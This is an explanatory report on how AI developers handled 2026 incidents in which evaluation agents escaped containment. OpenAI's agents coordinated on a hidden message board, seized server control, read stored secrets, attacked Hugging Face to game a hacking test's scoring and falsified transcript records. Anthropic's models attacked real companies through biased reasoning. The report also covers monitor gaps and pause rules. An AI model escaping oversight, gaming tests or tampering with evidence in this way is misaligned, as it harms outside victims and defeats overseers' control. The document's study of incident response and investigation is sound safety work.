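| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal credentials | Traced it to the same kind of evaluation and began stopping the runs |
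| 20 July | Hugging Face recognised credentials that OpenAI had found | Connected the two events, and told the public the next day |

The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The account of the earlier decisions therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

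A response can fail at this stage because the people deciding lack information that others in the company have. They may also misclassify the event, for instance by treating it only as a security fault when it is also a problem with the model's behaviour. Follow-up may be nobody's job, or the person responsible may lack the authority to stop the run. These failures need different remedies, so it helps to identify which occurred at each point.

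### Two warnings in May and June

OpenAI has not said publicly which team made the observation in late May, what the team decided or whether it told anyone. The information had not reached the leaders who handled the server crash in July.

One plausible reason is that researchers miscategorised the message board. Reward hacking is common in training, and OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. A researcher who saw the message board as another case of reward hacking would have treated it as a fault in the training environment and had no reason to call the security team. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incident.

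The delay mattered because OpenAI confirms that it trained a new model while the message board and the unintended internet access were still available. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates the start of training for this "highly persistent" model to 11 June. This was apparently the model that later drove the intrusion. If OpenAI had closed the message board and the internet access in late May, the new model would have had no message board to learn from when training began.

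On 27 June a tool raised an alert, and responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. They found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. They apparently did not discover that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before, but they knew enough to see that the agents were outside their limits.

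The main fault that day was therefore not missing information but, more likely, how the alert was categorised. Agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack things, so anyone who traces an attack to ExploitGym has an innocent explanation for it. But that explains only where the scanning came from, not whether it was allowed. The evaluation permitted attacks on practice targets, and OpenAI's research network was not one.

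It is less clear whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI says they "advised" that stopping was not required, which leaves open who made the final decision and whether anyone more senior heard about it. Ownership of the alert was probably weak too, since nothing suggests that anyone connected it with the observation a month earlier. The agents kept control of the server for another week, until the volume of their activity crashed it.

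### The crash and the restart

The crash forced a response because other people needed the server. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They opened a security incident, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next day, they removed a password that many agents had shared, blocked the known weak points and restricted what agents could ask the server to do. They also reported the flaw to the server software's developer.

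This would have been a reasonable response to a human intruder, whom the repairs would have locked out. But these intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and the company let them back in two days later. The repairs closed one route without changing the model's tendency to look for others. OpenAI's timeline records three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server on 6 July, about twelve hours after it came online. Agents probably made those attempts. If so, the attempts were a near miss in which the repair worked, and anyone watching would have learned that the behaviour had persisted. By just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents were back on the internet.

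The leaders responsible for incident response lacked important information when the evaluations resumed. OpenAI says that the existence of the message board and the significance of agents communicating with each other "were not apparent" to them. Yet on-call staff had identified the message board eight days before the crash investigation, and another team had seen it in May. The restart therefore reflected both missing information and a miscategorised incident. OpenAI did stop its cybersecurity evaluations for about two days, so a lack of authority was not the problem, but it used the time to repair the server rather than to find out why so many separate agents knew how to attack it.

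Jake Williams, a security practitioner quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), calls it negligent that OpenAI knew its agents were exploiting the server but did not add monitoring to catch further attempts. The changes OpenAI lists for 5 and 6 July support his claim that it added no monitoring, since all of them are restrictions. Extra monitoring would have taken little effort and could have caught further attempts if the repair had missed something.

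### How OpenAI learned what its agents had done

The intrusion itself produced no alert at OpenAI. The company already monitored the chain of thought of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents. However, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary it published with the technical report, acknowledges that those monitors did not run on these evaluations.

On 16 July, as Willison notes, Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. This gave OpenAI another chance to investigate its own agents. OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was among the victims, as companies normally do when a supplier reports a breach. Someone who knew about the previous two months might also have asked whether the attacking agents were OpenAI's, but apparently nobody was responsible for comparing outside attacks with the company's own evaluations.

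At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity on the server, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents took over more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

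OpenAI made the connection partly by accident on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's server.

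### Structural secrecy

One team saw the message board in May and on-call staff saw it in June, but the people who decided on the restart in July did not know what it meant. Nothing published suggests that anyone at OpenAI hid it. The pattern looks more like what Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy, one of the mechanisms that Barkett and colleagues find at AI developers.

In *System Effects*, a chapter comparing the Challenger and Columbia disasters, Vaughan writes that leaders' dependence on others for information was one of the things that "obscured problem seriousness from people responsible for oversight". At NASA, she writes, everyone knew about the damaged seals and the falling foam, but a sense of how dangerous they were did not travel up the hierarchy.

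The engineers who worked on each part of the shuttle assessed its risk and passed their evidence and conclusion up through four levels of review. The reviews were adversarial and open to all, but the people at the top relied on the project's own engineers for the analysis. If the engineers concluded that damage was acceptable, senior reviewers had little basis for challenging them, so each level approved the judgement of the level below. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests, and its outside safety panel visited only occasionally. Both usually heard about a problem only if the engineers had already called it serious.

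OpenAI's case fits this description in part. When on-call staff concluded on 27 June that the run could continue, they no longer had a reason to tell anyone else. Triage decisions determine what people higher up learn, so when staff wrongly judge an alert not serious, the mistake tends to stay hidden. But OpenAI's leaders seem to have known less than NASA's did, since they were unaware of both the message board and its significance. An ordinary lapse, such as a team forgetting to send a message, could explain that equally well. OpenAI has not published enough about who spoke to whom to show which explanation is right.

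A company can discipline or replace people who hide information, but if its structure loses information, new staff will lose it too. After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible and let working engineers take part in every level of review. But Vaughan reports that its safety offices still depended on money from the activities they oversaw, and NASA went on to accept the foam strikes.

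### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new protocol for misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against what the AI's developers intend) addresses each of the four kinds of fault. Parts of it were still only planned when OpenAI published it in August.

To address the categorisation problem, OpenAI is writing a list of triggers ranked by severity. They include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. The list will state which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. A responder would no longer have to work out whether a message board is a training fault or a security breach, because that kind of coordination would be a trigger either way. IANS's contributors similarly recommend that companies decide in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident.

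OpenAI has connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system that alerts both security and research staff, with the goal of doing so within 30 minutes of detection. The protocol will also name the teams that must take part in each response and specify who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

The most concrete change applies to the most severe alerts, which page staff at any hour. OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Thiokol's engineers faced that same burden before Challenger's launch.

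Pausing on an alert is worthwhile whenever the probability that the alert is real exceeds C/H, where C is the cost of a pause and H is the cost of an escape that someone could have stopped. If a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time and an escape costs $10 million, the threshold is 0.2%, or one in 500. Pausing on every flag would then be worthwhile even with the poor monitor in section 3, where about one flag in 112 was real.

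However, that monitor also produced about 10,000 flags a month. A company that paused that often would get little work done, and its staff would soon find reasons to call flags false. This is presumably why OpenAI reserves the rule for its most severe alerts. But an automated system makes the first judgement of severity, and that judgement determines whether the rule applies.

Different interpretations of "false" could also weaken the rule. On 27 June responders confirmed that the scanning was real and traced it to a test of hacking ability. One responder could call such a flag a true positive because the agents were scanning a network they should have left alone, while another could close it as a false positive because agents in a hacking test are expected to scan things. The new triggers should help, provided staff check the behaviour against what the exercise permits rather than what agents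 in such tests usually do.

A pause also helps little if the restart comes too soon, as it did on 7 July. OpenAI has promised to say who can approve a restart, but has not published what that person must know first. A useful condition for restarting would be a written explanation of why the agents behaved as they did, checked against every earlier alert about the same evaluation. In July, that check would have turned up the 27 June alert.

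### Would the new monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running, it would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

A page followed by a 30-minute decision would plausibly have left ample time to stop the runs before agents extracted internal data from Hugging Face. The first extraction came at 04:38 on 11 July, 76 hours after the agents regained internet access and about 60 hours after they began the new message board. They also wrote openly in their chains of thought about what they were doing, so a monitor would have had plenty of evidence.

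"More than a day" is a loose standard, since a page as late as 04:38 on 10 July would meet it. About 20 hours before that, agents had broken into a different target, an application that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. The claim is only about protecting Hugging Face, not every outside system.

The evidence for it is also weaker than it sounds. After the incident, OpenAI searched old transcripts with its latest monitoring methods, and it acknowledges using the investigation's findings to make the monitor better at recognising this type of behaviour. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, the test has the same weakness as Anthropic's test of its new live monitors on its own July incidents. A fairer test would use a version of the monitor from before July, or incidents its developers had not studied. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters a great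 deal in an evaluation where every agent is trying to hack something.

Even if the monitor had paged staff perfectly, a person would still have had to decide whether to stop the work. OpenAI's security tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. Staff let the work continue after the first alert, stopped it for two days after the second, and stopped it for good only after the third. The claim that monitoring would have prevented the breach therefore depends on the new pause rule at least as much as on the monitor.

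If the rule had been in place on 19 July, and notifying staff had taken 30 minutes and deciding another 30, they would have paused the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the stored secrets. In practice they might have taken longer, because the alert did not identify the evaluation responsible and responders had to trace it. OpenAI is building a tool that can halt all runs of a given type at once, which would let staff stop a suspect group of evaluations before identifying the exact source.

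### What hindsight adds

The hindsight objection to the Challenger memos also applies to the June alert. If the agents had never found a way into Hugging Face, the decision of 27 June would look like ordinary triage. OpenAI has not published how many other alerts its on-call staff handled that month or how many of those alerts were harmless.

Vaughan makes the same point about NASA in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. She argues that signs of danger the public later saw as undeniable had reached the engineers as weak, mixed or routine signals. A signal is weak when it comes from circumstances so unusual that nobody expects a repeat, mixed when good results follow the bad one and the problem seems solved, and routine when it occurs so often that people take it as normal.

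OpenAI's warnings can be read this way, though this is conjecture because no one has published what the staff were thinking. The observation in May may have looked like an oddity. An agent attacking things during a hacking test was close to routine, and an anonymous OpenAI employee quoted in *More on an internal OpenAI model hacking into HuggingFace* said that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". After 5 July the signals were mixed because the server was working again and the known flaw was closed.

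The objection is stronger for 16 July than for the restart on 7 July. On 16 July many groups could have been running AI agents, so it is understandable that OpenAI did not immediately suspect itself. But before the restart, responders knew that someone had taken administrator control of a server inside a supposedly closed environment, and the company's own staff had linked suspicious activity on that server to the evaluation it was about to resume. That was enough to see that the environment was not containing the agents, even without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face.

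OpenAI seems undecided about how much fault to admit. Its technical report states that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary published the same day uses "should have". By writing "should have", OpenAI accepts that its decision was wrong, whereas "could have" means only that a different decision was possible.

### When the concern reaches the decision makers

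Getting information to the right people does not guarantee a good decision. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence, and staff reviewed them. The company closed the account but did not tell the police. According to the Canadian authorities, in February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself.

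The Wall Street Journal first reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. Accounts differ on who decided against it. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) attributes the decision to the group itself, whereas The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes it to management. In either case, the concern reached the decision-makers, which did not happen before the Hugging Face intrusion.

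O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that reviewers had not referred the account to the police because they had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company's rules required. OpenAI has since relaxed the criteria, because a user planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, method and time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. This may well be true, but it has the same weakness as the claim about monitoring, since OpenAI revised its criteria with this case in mind.

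In lawsuits filed in September 2026, the victims' lawyers instead allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI denies this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part. The allegations are untested, and OpenAI has an interest in denying them. If OpenAI is right, the main remedy is a better threshold, but if the plaintiffs are right, the company needs to protect its investigators' judgement from people with other priorities. Tim Marple, a former member of the investigations team, goes further and wants the law to require companies to report violent threats.

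A company also cannot apply its new pause rule unchanged to cases like this. If a false alarm pauses an evaluation, the company loses only some time. A false report to the police can bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel, and it permanently exposes private conversations. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and very few of those who describe violence go on to commit it. In the terms used above, C is much larger for a referral than for a pause, and an innocent person bears much of it. H is also enormous when lives are at stake, so a lower threshold may still be right, but it would be a bad rule to report every case that the company cannot prove is harmless.

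Closing the account was a smaller step that the company could take without certainty, but it did not end the risk. OpenAI discovered the attacker's second account only after the authorities had released her name. A case should therefore not close automatically when an account is banned, just as the July case should not have closed automatically when the server was rebuilt. Someone first has to check whether the person or the agent has come back.

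### Teams of agents pass responsibility around too

AI agents can also notice a problem and leave it to others. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents read the message board, recognised the attack as unethical and withdrew, and a few tried to stop a transfer of private data. OpenAI's account does not mention any agent alerting a person.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents take less responsibility in a team than alone. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each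 and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. So the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided work among eight coders. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

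To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Each coder tended to stay within its own module, which was a reasonable way to follow its instructions but meant that no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Averaged over the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, so these behaviours statistically explain 84% of it.

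Three remedies did not reliably close the gap: review by other agents, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety, and requiring coders to escalate concerns to the manager. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file, worked better, raising the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. When the manager also wrote a safety document at the start, the gain rose to 32 points. This combination was the only remedy that worked reliably across the models.

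The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. The researchers assigned the safety lead themselves, so they could compare the results directly, but they only observed which teams happened to test and fix their programs. The model that annotated the transcripts also had access to the outcome of each run, which risks hindsight bias, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models came from Anthropic, and a team of identical agents is a poor stand-in for an on-call rota of people who know each other.

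Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the safety lead's success to both knowing the overall goal and having the authority to pursue it. Their escalation rule sent concerns to a project manager agent with less authority. The project manager could read the team's files but not edit them, so it had to ask another agent to act on a warning.

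## How investigations find causes or miss them

A company can stop an incident without learning what caused it, as OpenAI did when it repaired its server and restarted the evaluations two days later. Whether an investigation finds the cause depends on what the investigators look for, how much they are allowed to see and how long they have.

### Root cause analysis, step by step

Hospitals borrowed root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a range of tools rather than a single technique. In a typical investigation, the organisation appoints a team, ideally including people who know the work and others who know about risk. The team collects records, interviews staff and reconstructs what happened. It then asks what made each event possible, proposes changes and writes a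 report.

To investigate why the coding agent deleted 4,000 customer records, the team would want the agent's log, the file that held the password and that file's edit history. They would interview the engineer, the duty officer and whoever decided to run the agent overnight. Their timeline would start months before the deletion, on the day the engineer saved the password.

Many teams use a shortcut called the "5 whys". They ask why the incident happened, then ask why about each answer, about five times in all. The World Health Organization and England's National Health Service both promote the technique, but Card (2016), in *The problem with '5 whys'*, notes that its popularity is not based on evidence that it works.

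A team that follows only one chain of causes will probably never discover others that may also be true. The stray agent, for example, could delete the records because it had found a password in a file. The password was there because the approved password store was slow, and the store was slow because nobody had paid to upgrade it. Another team could start from the same deletion, ask why the agent looked for a password at all, and end at training that rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means.

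### Why investigators stop too soon

Peerally and colleagues object to the name "root cause analysis" because it suggests there is a single cause to find. *Root Cause Analysis*, a primer from an American health agency, adds that labelling a few faults as "causes" can hide how they fit with the rest of the system.

Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a surgeon put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the room, that an assistant had brought the wrong one, and that the double check had failed. The hospital made the surgeon personally responsible for choosing the lens, and added training, better paperwork and a poster. A year later, another patient at the hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. The investigators had described the first error accurately, but apparently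 had not found what made it easy for a competent person to pick up the wrong lens.

Teams often stop at what Peerally and colleagues call "a cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out anything the organisation thinks it cannot change. At the company with the stray agent, "The engineer should have used the password store" would suit almost everyone. It is true and easy to act on, and nobody would have to question the decision to run agents unattended near customer data.

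Hindsight makes such a cause look obvious. On the day the engineer saved the password, her colleagues may have taken dozens of similar shortcuts that never hurt anyone. Investigators can correct for this by writing down what each person knew at the time and checking how often the same decision was harmless.

Investigators also tend to find the kinds of causes they know how to look for. Using a timeline or a series of "why" questions encourages them to trace how one event led to the next, which makes it easy to leave out conditions that lasted for years, such as understaffing. Security specialists look for the vulnerability that let an intruder in, as OpenAI's responders seem to have done in July.

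Hospital investigators have 60 days to finish a report in Britain and 45 in the United States, according to Peerally and colleagues, who warn that finishing the report can replace learning as the goal. The investigators are usually local staff, who may have to work for years afterwards with the people they investigate. They also have no authority over the outside firms that supply drugs and equipment. An AI developer has a similar problem when another company builds its test environments.

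The American primer acknowledges that few data support the effectiveness of root cause analysis. A hospital that investigates a rare event cannot easily tell whether the event has become rarer, so the lack of data does not show that the method fails. Peerally and colleagues still think the method is promising. They want trained professionals to run it and hospitals to analyse many incidents together, because this may reveal patterns that a single case does not.

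### Blameless postmortems

Software companies investigate outages in a similar way and call the resulting document a postmortem. Many try to keep it blameless, which means the writers assume that the people involved acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask what in the system allowed an ordinary mistake to do so much damage. Managers agree not to use the document to punish anyone.

This mainly improves the information investigators receive. If the engineer who saved the password expects to lose her job, she may say she can't remember how it got there. If she feels safe, she can explain that the approved store kept failing and that half her team does the same thing.

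It is less clear what should happen when someone has behaved badly. Accident investigators in other industries do not set out to assign blame, as Peerally and colleagues point out, but people are still responsible for neglect or blatant violations. Hospitals that promise "no blame" still hold disciplinary hearings and face lawsuits, so their staff have reason to doubt the promise. Peerally and colleagues would have separate bodies handle learning and punishment, with clear rules on when investigators must refer a case.

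A blameless postmortem can also be too lenient on senior people. Investigators can say of almost any incident that "the system allowed it", but somebody chose the system and may need to defend that choice.

A blameless approach can hide a cause when the incident involves an AI model. Asking whether a model was reckless does not frighten people into silence, as asking the same about an engineer might, and the answer may reveal a fault in the model's training that engineers can correct. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) invoked "a blameless postmortem culture" and promised that the company would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which spared the partner that had built the test environment. It also treated the models' conduct leniently, in an analysis that Anthropic later revised.

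### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let outsiders examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

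OpenAI offered the investigators two days on site at the end of July, then invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. They agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI set the period to be examined as 26 June to 13 July, from the first time a model took administrator control of the server to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates suit a study of the attack, but they exclude the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later takeover of more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

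The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could restart the model partway through a transcript to see whether it would do the same thing again.

On its first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, it received 1,196, selected because they mentioned the main message board. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" with the fuller data. A sample chosen for signs of intrusion will over-represent the intrusion and leave out much of what led to it. If the inquiry had ended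 after the first visit, its explanation would probably have been wrong in important ways.

Three people could not have read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even if each transcript had been only a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 65,000 hours, more than 30 working years.

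The team therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the records and pick out passages for them to check by hand. Sol made mistakes that the team did not notice for some time. It left a lot of data out of an early draft of one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. For instance, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

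Sol had also taken part in the incident, since about 5% of the agents ran on it. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with that company.

### What the investigation established

The inquiry still produced a detailed account of the attack. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. To check that their records were reasonably complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the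 board.

They also corrected earlier accounts of the agents' motive. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how answers were scored on ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They feared that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating, though OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts in this way. Observers had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledges having made that mistake. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board.

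The agents already had the answers, and many of them had turned to cheating because their task was impossible, so OpenAI could not have removed the motive by guarding the answers better. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. Removing those tasks would take away much of the reason to cheat, although a well-behaved model would report that its task was impossible instead of cheating.

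Agents had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, the record showed an agent running one command when it had run another. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. The team also searched for agents that had considered alerting a human to the misconduct. Platformer reports that the team found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

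### What it could not establish

Wijk and colleagues could not explain why the model behaved like this, because its training was outside the inquiry's scope. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

The investigators also could not be sure that the message board was intact. By 19 July agents had administrator control of the cluster that ran it, and OpenAI did not copy the messages until the following day. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or altered anything important, because they had seen no successful attempt and little reason for agents to make one.

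OpenAI's own decisions, including the warnings it missed in May and June, were also out of scope. Readers have to rely on OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* for those. It states that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but OpenAI engaged those advisers, and Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before it came out.

Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". OpenAI twice widened their access when the investigators pointed out gaps, which a company intent on hiding something would probably not have done. The deeper problem is that the investigators needed an invitation. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls while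 they negotiated the text. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning in the public version, compared with more than 100 in the private one.

The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it is little help in judging OpenAI's management or its training.

### An explanation that changed in six weeks

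Anthropic was the first to investigate its 2026 incidents. All of them happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's test partner, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

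In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In a second exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. In a third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems.

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found these three incidents by the next day and published its account on 30 July. It judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so it seemed natural that they treated real computers as part of one.

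On 31 August Anthropic also blamed the models' recklessness and their motivated reasoning, which it later called biased reasoning. In its fuller assessment on 9 September, it tested the July explanation with experiments that investigators cannot run after a human accident.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. This gap suggests bias in how the model interpreted the evidence, because evidence that was misleading in itself should have misled the copies too. The comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies did not see the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false statement that there was no internet access. That statement gave the model a legitimate reason for doubt during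 the incident.

In another experiment, which did not depend on what the model believed, Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise just before a harmful action. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time, but only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The model could follow the rule, but its own recent activity soon influenced its behaviour more than the rule did.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted by the exercise. In reruns, it engaged with the real site about 69% of the time. Proof that the company was long-established made almost no difference, but a banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23% and a direct instruction cut it to zero.

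The fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered only in August, had another contributing cause, a broken command for giving up on the task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit, but the command did not work. During the same run, it tried to quit seven more times and also broke into an outsider's machine.

### What the first account would have left unfixed

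The July explanation pointed to secure test environments, better monitoring and closer checks on suppliers. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so the misconfiguration was a real cause. The company also promised in July to train its models more on the kind of behaviour Mythos 5 had shown, but did not explain where that behaviour came from.

Fixing the environments protects people only when a model is supposed to be isolated. In the incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, the institute had deliberately given the model, Mythos 5, internet access, so there was no accidental connection to close. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary in about 60% of simulated coding tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic acknowledged at the end of August that containment and monitoring do not address why a model acts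 dangerously.

Asking that question led Anthropic to examine one of its own decisions. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The training for the first included tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewarded the model for accepting failure. The second was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking needless questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misconduct.

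An inquiry that stopped at the open internet connection would have missed this decision. Closing the connection is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning involves asking how much safety training a company will give up for a more convenient product. Anthropic says it will not accept such a compromise in more powerful models.

The second explanation is also incomplete. Anthropic found no single root cause. The milder biased reasoning it saw in training did not increase as training went on, so the rewards did not obviously teach it. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these alignment tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. That supports the theory, but an AI model assigned the scores and the scenarios were simulated.

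The quick account was still useful. By 27 July, Anthropic had told its partner and the companies it could reach, and other developers could start checking their own tests. The mistake was to give a confident explanation after a week's work, before running the experiments that could test that explanation.

### What a full investigation would need

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a more thorough kind of inquiry that METR proposed soon after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. AI companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth. The researchers would ask what drove the misbehaviour, which parts of training produced it, and whether the planned remedies would work.

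The table compares METR's list with what OpenAI provided and what Anthropic announced for METR's investigation of its four incidents.

| What METR asks for | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Anthropic, announced July–September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability to run the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model | Sampling access, under discussion in July |
| Complete records | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them on the last visit | Wide-ranging access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
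| Staff interviews | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Access to training data | Out of scope | Not specified |
| Weeks or months | Six days | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |

Investigators can run the model to learn whether it would repeat the behaviour or whether the incident was a fluke. Staff can explain why they chose a certain safeguard. Investigators can also search training records to count how often the model did something similar and check whether it was rewarded. METR would ideally also have the model retrained without parts of its training data, to see whether the behaviour disappears. Anthropic ran a limited experiment of this kind when it compared versions of Mythos 5, and no outsider could have done so without the company's help.

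### Accident boards and company inquiries

The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate aviation accidents without an invitation. It can subpoena documents and testimony, and it decides how far back to look. In its investigation of the Washington collision, it could therefore examine years of the regulator's radar data and criticise the regulator's managers. The board cannot punish anyone or order changes, and American law bars litigants from using its reports in lawsuits for damages. Peerally and colleagues want a similar separation of learning from punishment in hospitals.

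But independent investigations take time. The board needed about a year to investigate the Washington collision, and an AI developer may release several new models in that time. Company staff can begin within hours, as Anthropic's did, and they already know how the training system works and which of its records are reliable. An outsider might have needed weeks to discover that there were two versions of Mythos 5.

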